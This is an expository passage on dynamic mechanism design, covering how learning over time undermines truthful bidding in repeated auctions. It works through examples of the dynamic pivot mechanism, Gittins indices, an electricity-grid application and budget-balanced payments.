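# Designing truthful mechanisms when participants learn over time and their actions reveal private information

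## One-shot truthful mechanisms and what repeated decisions change

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory concerned with choosing the rules of a collective decision when the participants know things that the rule-maker does not. A seller does not know what bidders would pay for a painting, and a council does not know how much each household wants a bridge. They could ask, but each person has a stake in the outcome and may do better by misreporting. Game theory usually takes the rules as fixed and works out how people will behave, whereas mechanism design starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) traces the field to papers that Leonid Hurwicz published between 1960 and 1973, the later of which introduced the term incentive compatibility. In the same years,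 William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found payment rules that make truthful reporting each person's best choice in a single decision, whatever anyone else does.

Many decisions recur, though. Advertisers bid repeatedly for the same search term, firms lease the same licence year after year, and people sign up for a gym without knowing how often they will go. Between decisions, participants learn about themselves, and rivals and the seller learn about them from their actions. Either kind of learning can give participants a reason to lie under rules that would make honesty their best choice in a one-time decision. Dynamic mechanism design studies how to choose rules in such settings.

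### Mechanisms, types and money

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's messages, usually reports or bids, into a decision and payments. A person's type is whatever they privately know that is relevant to payoffs. In a simple auction, the type is a single number, the most the bidder would pay. In a direct mechanism, each person's message is just a report of their type, which may be false. The mechanism is incentive compatible if honest reporting is best for each participant. Depending on the definition, it must be best whatever the others do or only best on average.

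Most of the theory assumes quasilinear payoffs: a participant who values decision x at v(x) and pays p receives a payoff of v(x) − p. Moving money from one person to another then leaves the total payoff unchanged, so the designer can pick the decision that creates the most total value, called the efficient decision, and use payments only to keep people honest. Truthfulness is much harder to achieve without payments. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* sets out the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers voting without money. When at least three outcomes are possible and people may rank them in any way, the only rule that nobody can ever manipulate is a dictatorship, in which one voter's ranking decides the outcome.

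### The second-price auction and the VCG payment

Suppose Carla values a painting at 9, and her two rivals value it at 7 and 4. If the seller gives the painting free to whoever states the highest value, everyone exaggerates. If the winner pays her own bid, Carla gains nothing by bidding 9, so she tries to guess the next-highest bid and go just above it. In a second-price auction, also called a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, Carla wins, pays 7 and gains 2.

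Her bid now decides whether she wins but not the price. Call the highest rival bid m. Carla wants to win when m is below 9 and lose when it is above 9, and a bid of 9 achieves both. A bid of 8 makes a difference only if m lies between 8 and 9, in which case she misses a purchase that would have made her better off. A bid of 11 makes a difference only if m lies between 9 and 11, in which case she pays more than the painting is worth to her. Every other bid sometimes does worse than 9 and never does better. This makes bidding 9 a dominant strategy, and Carla can follow it without studying her competitors.

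The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment extends the idea to any single decision. The designer collects reports, takes the decision with the highest total reported value, and charges each participant the loss that their presence causes the others. That loss is the highest total value the others could have had without the participant, minus the total value they get from the decision taken. Without Carla, the painting would have gone to the rival who values it at 7. Because she wins, the rivals get nothing, so she pays 7, as in the second-price auction.

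Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. A participant's payoff is her own value from the decision, plus the others' reported value from it, minus the value the others could have had without her. The last term does not depend on her report. The first two add up to the total value of the decision, using her true value and the others' reported values. The designer chooses the decision that maximises total reported value, so she does best by reporting her true value, whatever the others report.

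The same rule applies to decisions that aren't sales. Three neighbours value a shared well at 50, 40 and 30, and digging it costs 100. Their combined value is 120, so the well is worth digging, but it wouldn't be if any one of them were left out. Each pays the cost minus the well's value to the other two, so the first pays 100 − 70 = 30, the second 20 and the third 10. They have no reason to lie, but they pay only 60 in total, and someone else has to cover the remaining 40. Nisan shows that this shortfall is typical of such projects.

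So far we have implicitly assumed that Carla knows the painting is worth 9 to her and that her bid has no consequences beyond this sale.

### Types that change over time

When decisions repeat over a series of dates, each participant privately learns something at each date, everyone reports, and the designer makes a decision and collects payments. Participants add up their payoffs over time, multiplying each payoff by a fraction δ, the discount factor, for every date it is delayed. A participant's type at a given date is everything they privately know that bears on present and future payoffs, including beliefs about values still to be learned, so a price alone is not enough to describe it.

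A transition rule gives the probabilities with which today's type and decision produce tomorrow's type. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, write it as F(θ′ | θ, x), where θ is the present type, x the decision and θ′ the next type. They separate cases by whether x affects θ′. It does not if, for example, a supplier's cost next year equals a fixed fraction of this year's plus a random shock, whoever gets the contract. The designer then cannot change what people will learn, but can wait for it. Suppose one bidder values an object at 5, and a second will learn tomorrow, whatever happens today, whether it is worth 10 or 0 to her, with equal odds. Selling today yields an expected value of at most 5. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, selling tomorrow to whoever then values it more yields 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75.

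In other cases, what participants learn depends on the decisions made. In Bergemann and Välimäki's example, an employer learns how productive a worker is only in the periods when she employs him. Her type is a probability distribution over his productivity. She updates it by Bayes' rule after each period he works for her, and it stays the same when he works elsewhere. *Dynamic Market Design* (2026) lists learning by doing and experience goods, whose quality buyers discover by consuming them, as typical reasons that types depend on past decisions. The framework can also include newcomers by giving anyone who has not yet arrived a type that values every decision at zero.

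Values are private when no participant's information changes what a decision is worth to another. Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, state this assumption as the absence of any direct effect of others' private information on one's payoff. Indirect effects through prices are allowed. If a rival discovers that she loves or hates a good, the price I pay for it may change, and so may my profit, but the good is still worth the same to me. Values are interdependent when one participant's information does change what a decision is worth to another. If two companies bid for an oil field and only one has drilled a test well, the result affects what the field is worth to both, and VCG payments no longer guarantee honesty. The examples that follow all have private values.

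### A daily auction in which winning is the only way to learn

Ann and Ben compete to use a machine on each of two days, with no discounting. Ben values each day's use at 6. Ann values it at either 10 on both days or 0 on both, with equal odds, and she learns which only by using the machine. Both know these facts, but only Ann will see what her value turns out to be.

Suppose the owner runs a second-price auction each morning and both bid their current expected values. Ann bids 5 and Ben bids 6. Ben wins on day one and Ann learns nothing, so Ben wins again on day two. The total value is 12. If Ann gets the machine on day one instead, it yields 5 on average. On day two it goes to Ann if she found it worth 10 and to Ben otherwise, which yields 8 on average. The total is then 13 on average, so bidding current expected values does not lead to the better plan.

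Neither of them would bid that way. Day two is the last day, so its auction is an ordinary second-price auction and each bids their current expected value. Their expected profits on day two therefore depend only on who won on day one.

| Winner on day one | Bids on day two | Ann's expected profit on day two | Ben's expected profit on day two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann 10 or 0, Ben 6 | 2 | 3 |
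| Ben | Ann 5, Ben 6 | 0 | 1 |

If Ann won on day one, then half the time she knows the machine is worth 10 to her and buys it for 6, making a profit of 4. The other half of the time she bids 0, and Ben gets the machine for nothing and makes a profit of 6. Their expected profits on day two are therefore 2 for Ann and 3 for Ben. If Ben won on day one, he wins again on day two at a price of 5.

Winning on day one gives Ann 5 that day and an average of 2 the next. If she loses, she gets 0 the next day, so she bids 5 + 2 = 7. Ben gets 6 on day one and 1 the next day if he wins, but 3 the next day if he loses, so he bids 6 + 1 − 3 = 4. Ann wins and pays 4, and the efficient plan goes ahead. Neither bid matches the bidder's current value, which is 5 for Ann and 6 for Ben, and neither of them would bid their current value even if the other did. If Ben bid 6, Ann could win on day one at a loss of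 1 and gain 2 on average the next day. If Ann bid 5, Ben would make 2 over the two days by bidding 6 and 3 by letting her win.

Forward-looking bids reduce the owner's revenue. If everyone bid their current value, she would collect 5 a day, or 10 in all. With forward-looking bids, she collects 4 on day one and an average of 3 on day two. Total value rises by 1 and her revenue falls by 3, so the bidders together gain 4.

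The optimal bid generally equals the bidder's current value, plus the value of its future prospects after a win, minus the value of those prospects after a loss. *Online learning in repeated auctions* (2015) points out that the usual argument for bidding one's value assumes that bidders know it, which is often false online. Even bidders who know their value may do better by bidding less. *Learning to Bid in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Dynamic Values* (Heymann and Sakhi, 2026) studies advertisers who know that a second advertisement shown to the same person soon after the first is worth little, and that its value recovers with time. Their optimal bid at a time τ since the last win is k(τ) + V(0) − V(τ), or zero if that is negative. Here k(τ) is the current value of the impression, V(0) is the value of the bidder's prospects just after a win, and V(τ) is the value of those prospects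 if it does not win now. Winning resets τ to zero, which lowers the value of the next impressions, so the bidder bids below k(τ). To calculate V, the bidder must also know the distribution of rival bids, which it does not need to know in a one-shot auction.

Iyer, Johari and Sundararajan (2011), in *Mean Field Equilibria of Dynamic Auctions with Learning*, find that in a large market where everyone learns by winning, the best bid is the bidder's current expected value plus the expected benefit of one more observation of their own value. Ann's bid of 5 + 2 has this form. Ben's discount has no counterpart in their model, because each bidder there treats the distribution of rival bids as fixed. Ben shades his bid because he faces one rival whose bid tomorrow depends on whether she wins today. If Ann's possible values were 9 and 1, with the same average, Ben's best bid would rise from 4 to 4.5.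 With a third bidder, the simple sum no longer gives the best bid, because the value of losing then depends on who wins.

Ann's win on day one happened to be efficient, but repeated auctions don't guarantee efficiency. A supplement to Bergemann and Välimäki's *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (2010) shows this with an example that involves no learning. One firm has a job for a machine every week, and another has a single job. Suppose each weekly job is worth 10, the single job is worth 2, the discount factor is 0.9, and the owner auctions each week by raising the price until one firm drops out. The efficient plan never does the single job and is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. To carry it out through the auction, the first firm must pay 2 every week, because the second keeps bidding, and its profits are worth 80. If it lets the second firm win once, the second firm leaves and the first has the machine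 for free from the next week, which is worth 90. It therefore steps aside, and total value falls to 92. With the other numbers unchanged, the first firm would outbid the second every week only if each of its jobs were worth at least 20. Bergemann and Välimäki's own mechanism restores both honesty and efficiency here by charging each participant for its effect on the others, both now and in the future.

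### A bid that sets tomorrow's price

Learning by the seller causes a different problem, since it can make underbidding more profitable than bidding truthfully. A buyer knows she values a good at 10 on each of two days. On day one she faces a rival bid of 4 in a second-price auction. On day two she has no rival, and the seller offers her the good at the price she bid on day one. If she bids 10 on day one, she pays 4 and gains 6, then faces a price of 10 and gains nothing, for a total of 6. If she bids 5, she still wins and pays 4, then buys at 5 on day two and gains another 5, for a total of 11.

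Honest bidding is still the dominant strategy in the first auction taken alone. It costs her 5 because the seller uses her bid a second time. Being unsure what the rival will bid does not make honesty her best choice either. Suppose the rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, and the seller charges her first bid on day two whether or not she won with it. Raising her bid by one unit then raises the day-two price by one unit for certain, but adds only a one-in-ten chance of winning on day one, for a gain of at most 10. Her best bid is therefore zero, which earns her an expected 10 over the two days, against 5 for honest bidding.

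Economists call this restraint the ratchet effect. People hold back today because doing well would bring them worse terms tomorrow. The effect arises when the seller lacks commitment, meaning she cannot bind herself today to rules she will later want to change. If she could credibly promise to ignore the first bid when setting future terms, the buyer would bid 10. A seller who expects shading will not take a bid of 5 at face value, and the buyer knows this.

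Online sellers face the same temptation in practice. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) models a seller whose algorithm sets a personal reserve price for each buyer, the minimum she must bid to win, and updates it from past bids. The winner pays the higher of her own reserve and the highest qualifying rival bid. Each round looks like a second-price auction, but a buyer's bids affect her later reserves. *Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions* (2018) studies the buyer's side. It writes her expected payoff as a function of her value, the competition and her rule for shading, or bidding below her value, and then looks for the best rule.

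A two-period set-up in Yoon (2021), in *Dynamic mechanism design*, shows where both kinds of trouble enter. Let a participant of type θ report r on day one. The payoff is

v(θ, x(r)) − p(r) + δ × E[ U(θ′; r) ], with θ′ drawn from F(· | θ, x(r)).

Here x(r) and p(r) are the decision and payment that follow report r, and U(θ′; r) is the day-two payoff of someone who reported r and now has type θ′. In a one-shot mechanism, only v and p appear. Ann's problem comes from the transition rule F, because the day-one decision determines what she will know on day two. The problem for the buyer whose value is 10 comes from the r in U, because the seller remembers the report and uses it to set the later terms.

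### Equilibrium and beliefs

Without dominant strategies, predicting behaviour requires an account of what participants expect of each other. The standard one is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each participant and a set of beliefs. Each strategy must be a best reply given those beliefs after every history of play, and participants must update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

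Ann and Ben's bids show why the equilibrium must specify behavior "after every history." Ben never wins on day one in equilibrium, but the bids of 7 and 4 both depend on what would happen on day two if he did, when Ann would bid 5 and he would win at that price. Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after an event that has probability zero in equilibrium. If every buyer were expected to bid either 4 or 8, a seller could not use the rule to interpret a bid of 5.

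Iyer and colleagues object that the equilibrium is intractable, because each bidder must track beliefs about everything she doesn't know, and the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of bidders and with time. They also find it implausible that bidders forecast exactly how each competitor will respond to today's bid. They propose their large-market approximation instead, and prove that a bidder's loss from following it when everyone else does shrinks as the number of bidders grows.

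The revelation principle still simplifies the designer's search for rules, because a direct mechanism with honest reports can achieve whatever any mechanism achieves in equilibrium. Bergemann and Välimäki credit Roger Myerson with the dynamic version. In 1986 he showed that it is enough to consider mechanisms in which people report new information truthfully as it arrives. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (2026) proves a version for settings where participants also take actions that no one else sees, after the designer has announced the decision and payments. Its direct mechanism includes a disclosure policy, a rule for what participants are told between rounds that the designer commits to in advance. The paper's truthfulness condition, joint perfect Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires truthful reporting and the intended hidden actions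 to form an equilibrium together.

### Three forms of truthfulness

The strongest requirement is dominant-strategy truthfulness, under which honesty is best whatever the others do. The second-price auction and VCG payments meet it for a single decision. Almost no mechanism meets it when decisions repeat, because others can respond later to what a participant did earlier. Suppose Ann perversely plans to bid 1,000 on day two of the daily auction if Ben won on day one, and 0 if he lost. Ben's best bid on day one is then 0, because losing gets him the machine free on day two, while winning shuts him out that day. If Ann instead plans to stay away on day two whatever happens, his best bid is 6. No single bid is best against both plans. In a one-shot sealed auction, Ann could not punish or reward Ben's bid, because she would submit hers without seeing it. Bergemann and Välimäki note that efficient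 dynamic mechanisms will not in general have dominant strategies.

Periodic ex post truthfulness requires only that honesty be best for each participant when the others report honestly, whatever their current types and whatever has happened so far. With private values and a single decision, this is no weaker than dominance, because any report a rival might make, true or false, is one that some type of rival would make honestly. Over several dates it is weaker, because assuming that the others report honestly rules out plans like Ann's. A participant would still report honestly after seeing everyone else's current reports, so she needs no beliefs about what the others know today. She does need to know the transition rule, because her own prospects and the designer's efficient decision both depend on it.

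The condition is "periodic" because Bergemann and Välimäki define it relative only to the information received up to and including the current period. Suppose Ann bids 7 on day one and pays 4. If she then discovers that the machine is worthless to her, she would rather have lost, and the efficient choice in hindsight would have been to give Ben the machine on both days, for a total value of 12 instead of 6. Her bid was still right when she made it, because no one could have known this before she used the machine.

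Bayesian truthfulness is the weakest of the three. It requires only that honesty be best on average, given one's beliefs about the others and assuming they are honest. Suppose two bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 10. The seller gives the good to the bidder who reports the higher value and charges her half of her report. If her rival is honest, a bidder with value v who reports r wins with probability r/10 and then gains v − r/2. Her expected gain is largest at r = v, so honesty is best on average. But if a bidder with value 8 learns that her rival has reported 2, she does better to report slightly more than 2 and pay about 1 than to report honestly and pay 4.

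A contingent deviation is a lie that a participant tells only after learning something about the others from earlier reports or decisions. Such lies are impossible in a single sealed round. When decisions repeat, each round's outcome reveals information about the reports behind it, so a mechanism that was truthful on average may no longer be truthful by the second round. Bergemann and Välimäki avoid this problem by requiring their efficient mechanisms to meet the periodic ex post standard, which lets the designer publish every report and decision as they occur. They also observe that participants are easier to keep honest when they are told less. A designer who requires only Bayesian truthfulness therefore has to choose the disclosure policy together with the payments.

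## Setting payments for an efficient plan when values are learned over time

In a repeated second-price auction, the bidders have to plan ahead themselves. Their calculations sometimes lead to the efficient plan, as Ann and Ben's did, but not always. In the dynamic pivot mechanism of Bergemann and Välimäki, the designer plans ahead instead. At each date the participants report their types. The designer computes the efficient plan from the reports and charges each participant for the effect of their presence on everyone else, now and later.

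### From the plan to the payments

Let θ stand for the list of everyone's current types. The designer first computes W(θ), the highest total value the participants can expect from today onwards:

W(θ) = max over x of { Σⱼ vⱼ(x, θⱼ) + δ E[ W(θ′) | θ, x ] }

The sum is what all participants together get from decision x today. The last term is the most they can together expect afterwards, given how x affects tomorrow's types. W appears on both sides, so if there is a fixed last date, the designer solves for W at that date first and works backwards. The best decision today is x*.

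The designer then repeats the calculation without participant i. This gives W₋ᵢ(θ), the highest total value the others could expect on their own, and x₋ᵢ, the decision that would be best for them today. Participant i's marginal contribution, Mᵢ(θ) = W(θ) − W₋ᵢ(θ), is the amount by which their presence raises total value.

The payments should leave each participant expecting exactly their marginal contribution, at every date and not just at the start. Today's payoff must therefore be Mᵢ(θ) − δ E[ Mᵢ(θ′) | θ, x* ], which is today's marginal contribution less the part still to come. The payment that achieves this is

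pᵢ(θ) = Σ over j ≠ i of [ vⱼ(x₋ᵢ, θⱼ) − vⱼ(x*, θⱼ) ] + δ { E[ W₋ᵢ(θ′) | θ, x₋ᵢ ] − E[ W₋ᵢ(θ′) | θ, x* ] }

The sum is the ordinary VCG payment, which is the other participants' loss today. The term in braces is new and measures how much today's decision worsens or improves their prospects from tomorrow on.

For Ann and Ben, the efficient plan gives Ann the machine on day one and is worth 13. Ben alone would get 12 from the machine and Ann alone would get 10, so Ann's marginal contribution is 1 and Ben's is 3. Ann's use on day one costs Ben 6 and doesn't change what the machine is worth to him on day two, so she pays 6. Ben changes nothing on day one, so he pays nothing. On day two the mechanism is an ordinary second-price auction.

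| Date and case | Machine goes to | Ann pays | Ben pays | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | Ann | 6 | 0 | −1 on average | 0 |
| Day two, Ann has learned 10 | Ann | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Day two, Ann has learned 0 | Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Ann expects −1 + 2 = 1 and Ben expects 3, as intended. The owner collects 6 on day one and an average of 3 on day two, for an expected total of 9. This equals Ben's expected loss from Ann's presence, since he would expect 12 without her and expects 3 with her. With forward-looking bids in two second-price auctions, the owner collected only 7 and Ann kept 3, because Ann paid only Ben's low bid on day one.

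### Why honesty is a best reply

To show that a participant cannot gain from any series of lies, it is enough to show that they can never gain from a single lie followed by honesty. Game theorists call this the one-shot deviation principle.

Suppose participant i's report leads the designer to take decision x today. The participant gets vᵢ(x, θᵢ), pays the charge for x, and expects a marginal contribution from tomorrow on. Putting the payment formula into this sum, the terms for the others' future prospects cancel, and what remains is

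Σⱼ vⱼ(x, θⱼ) + δ E[ W(θ′) | θ, x ] − W₋ᵢ(θ)

The first two terms are the total value of taking x today and following the efficient plan afterwards. The third does not depend on i's report. So participant i wants the designer to choose the decision with the highest total value, and the designer will do so if i reports honestly. This holds for any current types of the others and any history, so the mechanism is periodic ex post truthful.

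Ann's expected gain from going first equals the resulting gain in total value. Let q be the chance that she values the machine at 10, and suppose q is below 0.6, so that without a trial she would lose to Ben on day two. If she goes first, she expects to gain 10q − 6 on day one and 4q on day two, or 14q − 6 in all. Expected total value is 6 + 14q if Ann goes first and 12 if Ben has both days, so the difference is also 14q − 6. Ann therefore wants to go first exactly when it is efficient, which is when q is above 3/7.

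Ben also cannot gain by overstating his value to get the machine on day one. If he claims that it is worth 9 to him that day, he gets it and pays Ann's expected loss of 5, for a gain of 1. Ann has learned nothing new by day two, so he gains another 1 then. His total gain is 2, compared with 3 if he reports honestly.

### Charging for delay

The term for future prospects matters most when a participant's use of the machine only delays the others. Bergemann and Välimäki work through a queue in which each firm has one job and the machine can do one job a week. Suppose three firms have jobs worth 10, 6 and 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. The efficient plan does the jobs in that order, so the first firm delays the other two by a week. Without the first firm, their jobs would be worth 6 + 0.9 × 2 = 7.8, and the delay reduces that value by a tenth. The first firm therefore pays 0.78, the second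 0.2 and the third nothing. A one-time auction would charge the first firm 6.

The same charge corrects the auction that failed in the previous section, in which one firm had a job worth 10 every week and another had a single job worth 2. Each week the first firm works, it delays the second firm's job by a week, which lowers that job's present value from 2 to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The first firm therefore pays 0.2 a week instead of the auction price of 2. If it works every week, its profits are worth 9.8 ÷ 0.1 = 98. Letting the second firm go first would still be worth 90, so the first firm no longer has a reason to step aside.

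The gap between 2 and 0.2 also explains why designers cannot just run a VCG auction at every date. If the charge covers only the loss a participant causes the others today, the participant can gain by steering them into a position where they have less to lose tomorrow. Cavallo, Parkes and Singh had already identified this problem in 2006, when they first presented the work published as *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (2012). They study a planner, such as a taxi dispatcher, who knows how each participant's situation evolves but not what it currently is. A driver may lie about where his cab is to get more fares.

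The first scheme pays each participant, at each date, the total value that the others receive. Everyone then wants what is best for the group, but the planner must pay out the plan's total value multiplied by one less than the number of participants, which is 13 for Ann and Ben. The second scheme recovers this money by charging each participant a fixed instalment at every date. The planner computes the instalment once, from the starting position, as the value the others can expect under the plan. Participants can't influence it later, so they still have an incentive to be honest. The payments and charges cancel out on average.

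The instalment does not adjust to events, though, so participants may come to regret joining. In an example from Cavallo and colleagues, one participant earns 0.4 in every period. The other will earn either 1 in every period or 0 in every period, with equal odds. The first receives the second's earnings and pays an instalment of 0.5. If the second earns 0, the first loses 0.1 in every period from then on and would like to leave. The dynamic pivot mechanism charges the first participant nothing, because their presence changes nothing for the other. More generally, it recomputes each charge from current reports, and the term for future prospects removes the gain from steering.

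Participants in the pivot mechanism are willing to stay at every date because their expected payoff from staying is their marginal contribution, which is never negative in this model. Ann can still end up with a loss, because if she finds the machine worthless, she is down by 6 after day one and leaving then would not recover it.

Payments are also never negative, provided the others could take all the same decisions if one participant left. *Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) proposes a way for a retailer and its suppliers to plan deliveries together. The condition fails there because there is no joint plan without the supplier. Joining still leaves nobody worse off, but the VCG payments typically run a deficit.

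### When to pay, and how much the designer must promise

Participants in this model care about the expected discounted sum of their payments, so a designer could move payments between dates without changing anyone's incentives at the outset. Bergemann and Välimäki restrict the timing because late payments require people to keep promises about money and open accounts are a nuisance to maintain. Under their efficient exit condition, participants neither pay nor receive anything once they can no longer affect any decision.

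They prove that the dynamic pivot mechanism is then the only efficient mechanism that is periodic ex post truthful and keeps participation voluntary at every date. The proof needs a wide range of possible types, including participants who will never value anything again and participants who value one particular decision today, by any amount, and nothing afterwards.

Such short-lived types rule out every other schedule. If the owner let Ann use the machine free on day one and charged her more on day two, someone who wanted it only for day one, and valued it at 1, could claim to have Ann's prospects, take it from Ben and leave before paying. If the owner instead collected all 9 on day one and nothing on day two, Ann could report 10 even after discovering that the machine was worth only 1 to her, and take it from Ben for free.

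Without the conditions on exit and participation, more mechanisms qualify, but they all share one form. Yoon shows that an efficient mechanism is periodic ex post truthful only if each participant's expected total payment equals an amount that their report cannot affect, minus the value the others get from the plan. The result extends a classic theorem about one-shot VCG payments to this setting, and it assumes that participants may have any values and transition rules.

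An efficient plan also requires little commitment from the designer. The designer solves for the plan backwards, so its instructions for day two are already the best ones for day two. If the owner threw the plan away overnight and computed a new one in the morning, she would still give Ann the machine if Ann has learned that her value is 10, and give it to Ben otherwise. Bergemann and Välimäki conclude that the designer needs to commit only to the payments it has announced for the current period. Those payments depend on current reports, not past ones, so participants have no reason to fear that the seller will remember today's report and raise tomorrow's price because of it.

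This works because the designer wants to maximize total value. An owner who wanted money would rather charge Ann 10 than 6 once Ann has reported 10 on day two. The owner would need to commit in advance to the lower price, and Ann would need to believe that commitment.

### What the designer must know and compute

The one-shot VCG rule needs no probabilities because the designer only adds up reported values, but the dynamic version requires the designer to know the transition rules and the participants to agree with the designer about them. The owner had to know that one day's use settles the question to work out that Ann should go first whenever q is above 3/7. Bergemann and Välimäki's 2017 survey lists independence from such details among the attractive properties of one-shot VCG payments that dynamic mechanisms lose. One line of work, which includes *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves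 Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025), lets the seller learn the transition rules while running the mechanism.

Types must also evolve independently. Participant i's charge depends on what the others could expect without i, which the designer calculates from the others' reports alone. If Ann's experience with the machine also revealed something about its value to Ben, her report would change the designer's forecast for Ben, and so her own charge. Paying each participant the total value the others receive, without any offsetting charge, would still keep everyone honest, according to the survey, but would be very expensive. Values must be private, since otherwise Ann's report would change the value the designer credits to Ben. Everyone must also discount the future at the same rate.

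Even with all this knowledge, the computation can be infeasible. The designer has to solve the planning problem once with everyone and once without each participant, or 21 times for 20 participants. Each problem covers every combination of the included participants' types. With ten possible types per participant, the problem with everyone covers 10²⁰ combinations.

An exception arises when one participant at a time uses a resource and only the user's type changes, as with a machine whose value people discover by using it. John Gittins showed in the 1970s that the designer can then score each participant separately and always choose the one with the highest score. This score, called the Gittins index, is the steady daily value at which the designer would be indifferent between trying the participant and taking that value forever. Suppose Ann and Ben's problem goes on indefinitely with a discount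 factor of 0.9. Ben's index is 6. Ann's is about 9.1, although the machine is worth only 5 to her on average, because the designer can drop her after one bad day and keep her after a good one.

Bergemann and Välimäki show that the payments also become simple in this case. The user pays (1 − δ)W₋ᵢ, which is the others' total value spread evenly over time, and nobody else pays. With Ben as her only rival, Ann pays 6 for each day's use. If a third person, Dan, has the same prospects as Ann, then Ben and Dan could expect a total value of 77 from the machine without her, and she pays 7.7 a day. This is more than either rival currently expects to gain from a day's use, because her use also delays finding out whether Dan values the machine at 10. Her price stays at 7.7 for as long as she keeps the machine, whatever she learns about it.

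The index also makes the scheme of Cavallo and colleagues workable, because computing time then grows in proportion to the number of participants. Their planner estimates the charges by simulating the plan instead of computing them exactly. A single simulated run is enough to keep participants honest, because the estimate is right on average and the participant cannot influence it. More runs only make the charges vary less. Participants can also compute and report their own indices.

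Bergemann and colleagues take a different approach for their retailer, which decides how many units to deliver to each warehouse each week. A complete type would be impractical to write down, so each company supplies a software agent instead. A coordinator proposes a plan with prices, the agents reply with the plans they would prefer, and the coordinator adjusts the proposal until they agree. If each company's gains diminish as quantities grow, this process converges to the efficient plan. Computing each payment then requires another full run with one agent removed. To handle changing demand, the researchers apply the dynamic pivot mechanism to a rolling six-week horizon.

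### When the others may lie

Honesty is not a dominant strategy for Ann, because it is best for her only if Ben is honest too. Suppose Ben will report 100 on day two whenever Ann had the machine on day one. If Ann is honest, she pays 6 on day one for something worth 5 on average, then loses the machine on day two whatever she has learned. Her expected payoff is −1. If she had claimed on day one that the machine was certainly worthless to her, her payoff would have been 0.

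Carrying out this plan would hurt Ben, who would pay 10 for something worth 6 to him whenever Ann had learned that her value was 10. So perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules it out. The owner could also reject the report because she knows that Ben's value does not change, but she couldn't if his value might jump overnight.

Smaller lies by Ben can also make it profitable for Ann to lie, even if he is honest the next day. Suppose he reports 6.8 on day one and the truth, 6, on day two. If Ann is honest, the owner computes that Ben should have the machine on both days, and Ann gets nothing. If Ann overstates her chance of a high value as 60 percent, she gets the machine, pays 6.8, and expects 5 − 6.8 + 2 = 0.2. If Ben kept reporting 6.8 on day two, she would expect to lose 0.2 from the same exaggeration. Ma and Kumar (2019), in *Incentive Compatibility in Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, identify this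 as the general difficulty. Honesty remains a best reply to a rival who lies consistently, meaning one who goes on to report whatever would have followed from the first lie, but a rival need not be consistent. They conjecture that when types change at random, no mechanism can in general make honesty dominant and decisions efficient.

The difficulty disappears when nothing is random, because participants can then report everything at the start and the designer can charge one VCG payment for the whole future. Ma and Kumar also get close to dominance in one important class of random systems, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian systems. They apply this to an electricity grid, whose operator must keep supply and demand equal at every moment. Each participant has a state, such as the charge in a battery. Tomorrow's state is a fixed multiple of today's, plus a fixed multiple of the energy used or produced,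 plus a normally distributed random shock that is independent of everyone else's. Costs rise with the square of the state and the square of the energy.

The operator asks participants only for the latest shock to their state, not the state itself. It works out how to adjust everyone's energy, now and at all later dates, in response to the reported shocks, assuming no more shocks will come. It then charges each participant a VCG payment for that adjustment alone. At the next date, it repeats the process with the new shocks, adding new adjustments and payments to the earlier ones.

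In these systems the best response to a state is always the same multiple of it, and the multiple depends only on the system's parameters. As a result, the layers add up to the efficient plan, and because future shocks average zero, future adjustments also average zero whatever anyone reports today. A lie today cannot change the payments a participant should expect later, so honesty is the unique best choice at each date, even if the others are lying at that date or have lied before. The proof assumes that everyone will act rationally at later dates, so it rules out a threat like Ben's 100, as equilibrium does. In a simulation with two generators and two consumers, one generator earned 27.8 by reporting its shocks honestly, 25.4 by shifting every report down by 0.1, and 25.2 by shifting every report up by 0.1.

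If the shocks are not normally distributed, honest reporting is still optimal, but the plan is only the best among those that respond in proportion to the states. The requirement that the operator know the parameters is harder to relax. Ma and Kumar give an example with four participants and four dates in which participants also report their own parameters at the start. An honest participant earns 0.629, but one that overstates how costly it finds deviations in its state and then reports no shocks earns 0.631, so honest reporting is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

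They suggest that the operator could learn the parameters from the day-ahead market, where participants commit to quantities a day before delivery and a single VCG payment gives them a reason to report truthfully. But participants who expect the operator to reuse those reports in the real-time market would have a reason to distort them, like the buyer whose first bid set her later price.

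## Balancing the budget when reports reveal information to others

Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, Ann and Ben create a total value of 13 from the machine and pay its owner 9. If they own the machine jointly, there is no separate owner to receive the 9, and they cannot share it between themselves because a refund changes incentives. If each got back half of what Ann pays, her real price on day two would be 3 instead of 6, and she would take the machine from Ben even if it had turned out to be worth only 4 to her. They would have to give the money to an outsider or burn it. Other groups collect too little, like the three neighbours who paid only 60 towards a well that cost 100. Athey and Segal want payments that sum to zero because a group may have no outside source of funds and because burning money is a waste.

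Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that payments generally cannot sum to zero if honesty is a dominant strategy and decisions are efficient. A group that must balance its budget and still decide efficiently therefore has to accept a weaker form of truthfulness.

### The expected-externality payment

Kenneth Arrow, and Claude d'Aspremont with Louis-André Gérard-Varet, found a solution for one-time decisions in 1979. Economists call it the AGV mechanism. Each participant receives a payment equal to the average effect of her report on the others, which the designer calculates from the probabilities of the others' types rather than their actual reports. The others pay it in equal shares, so no money enters or leaves the group.

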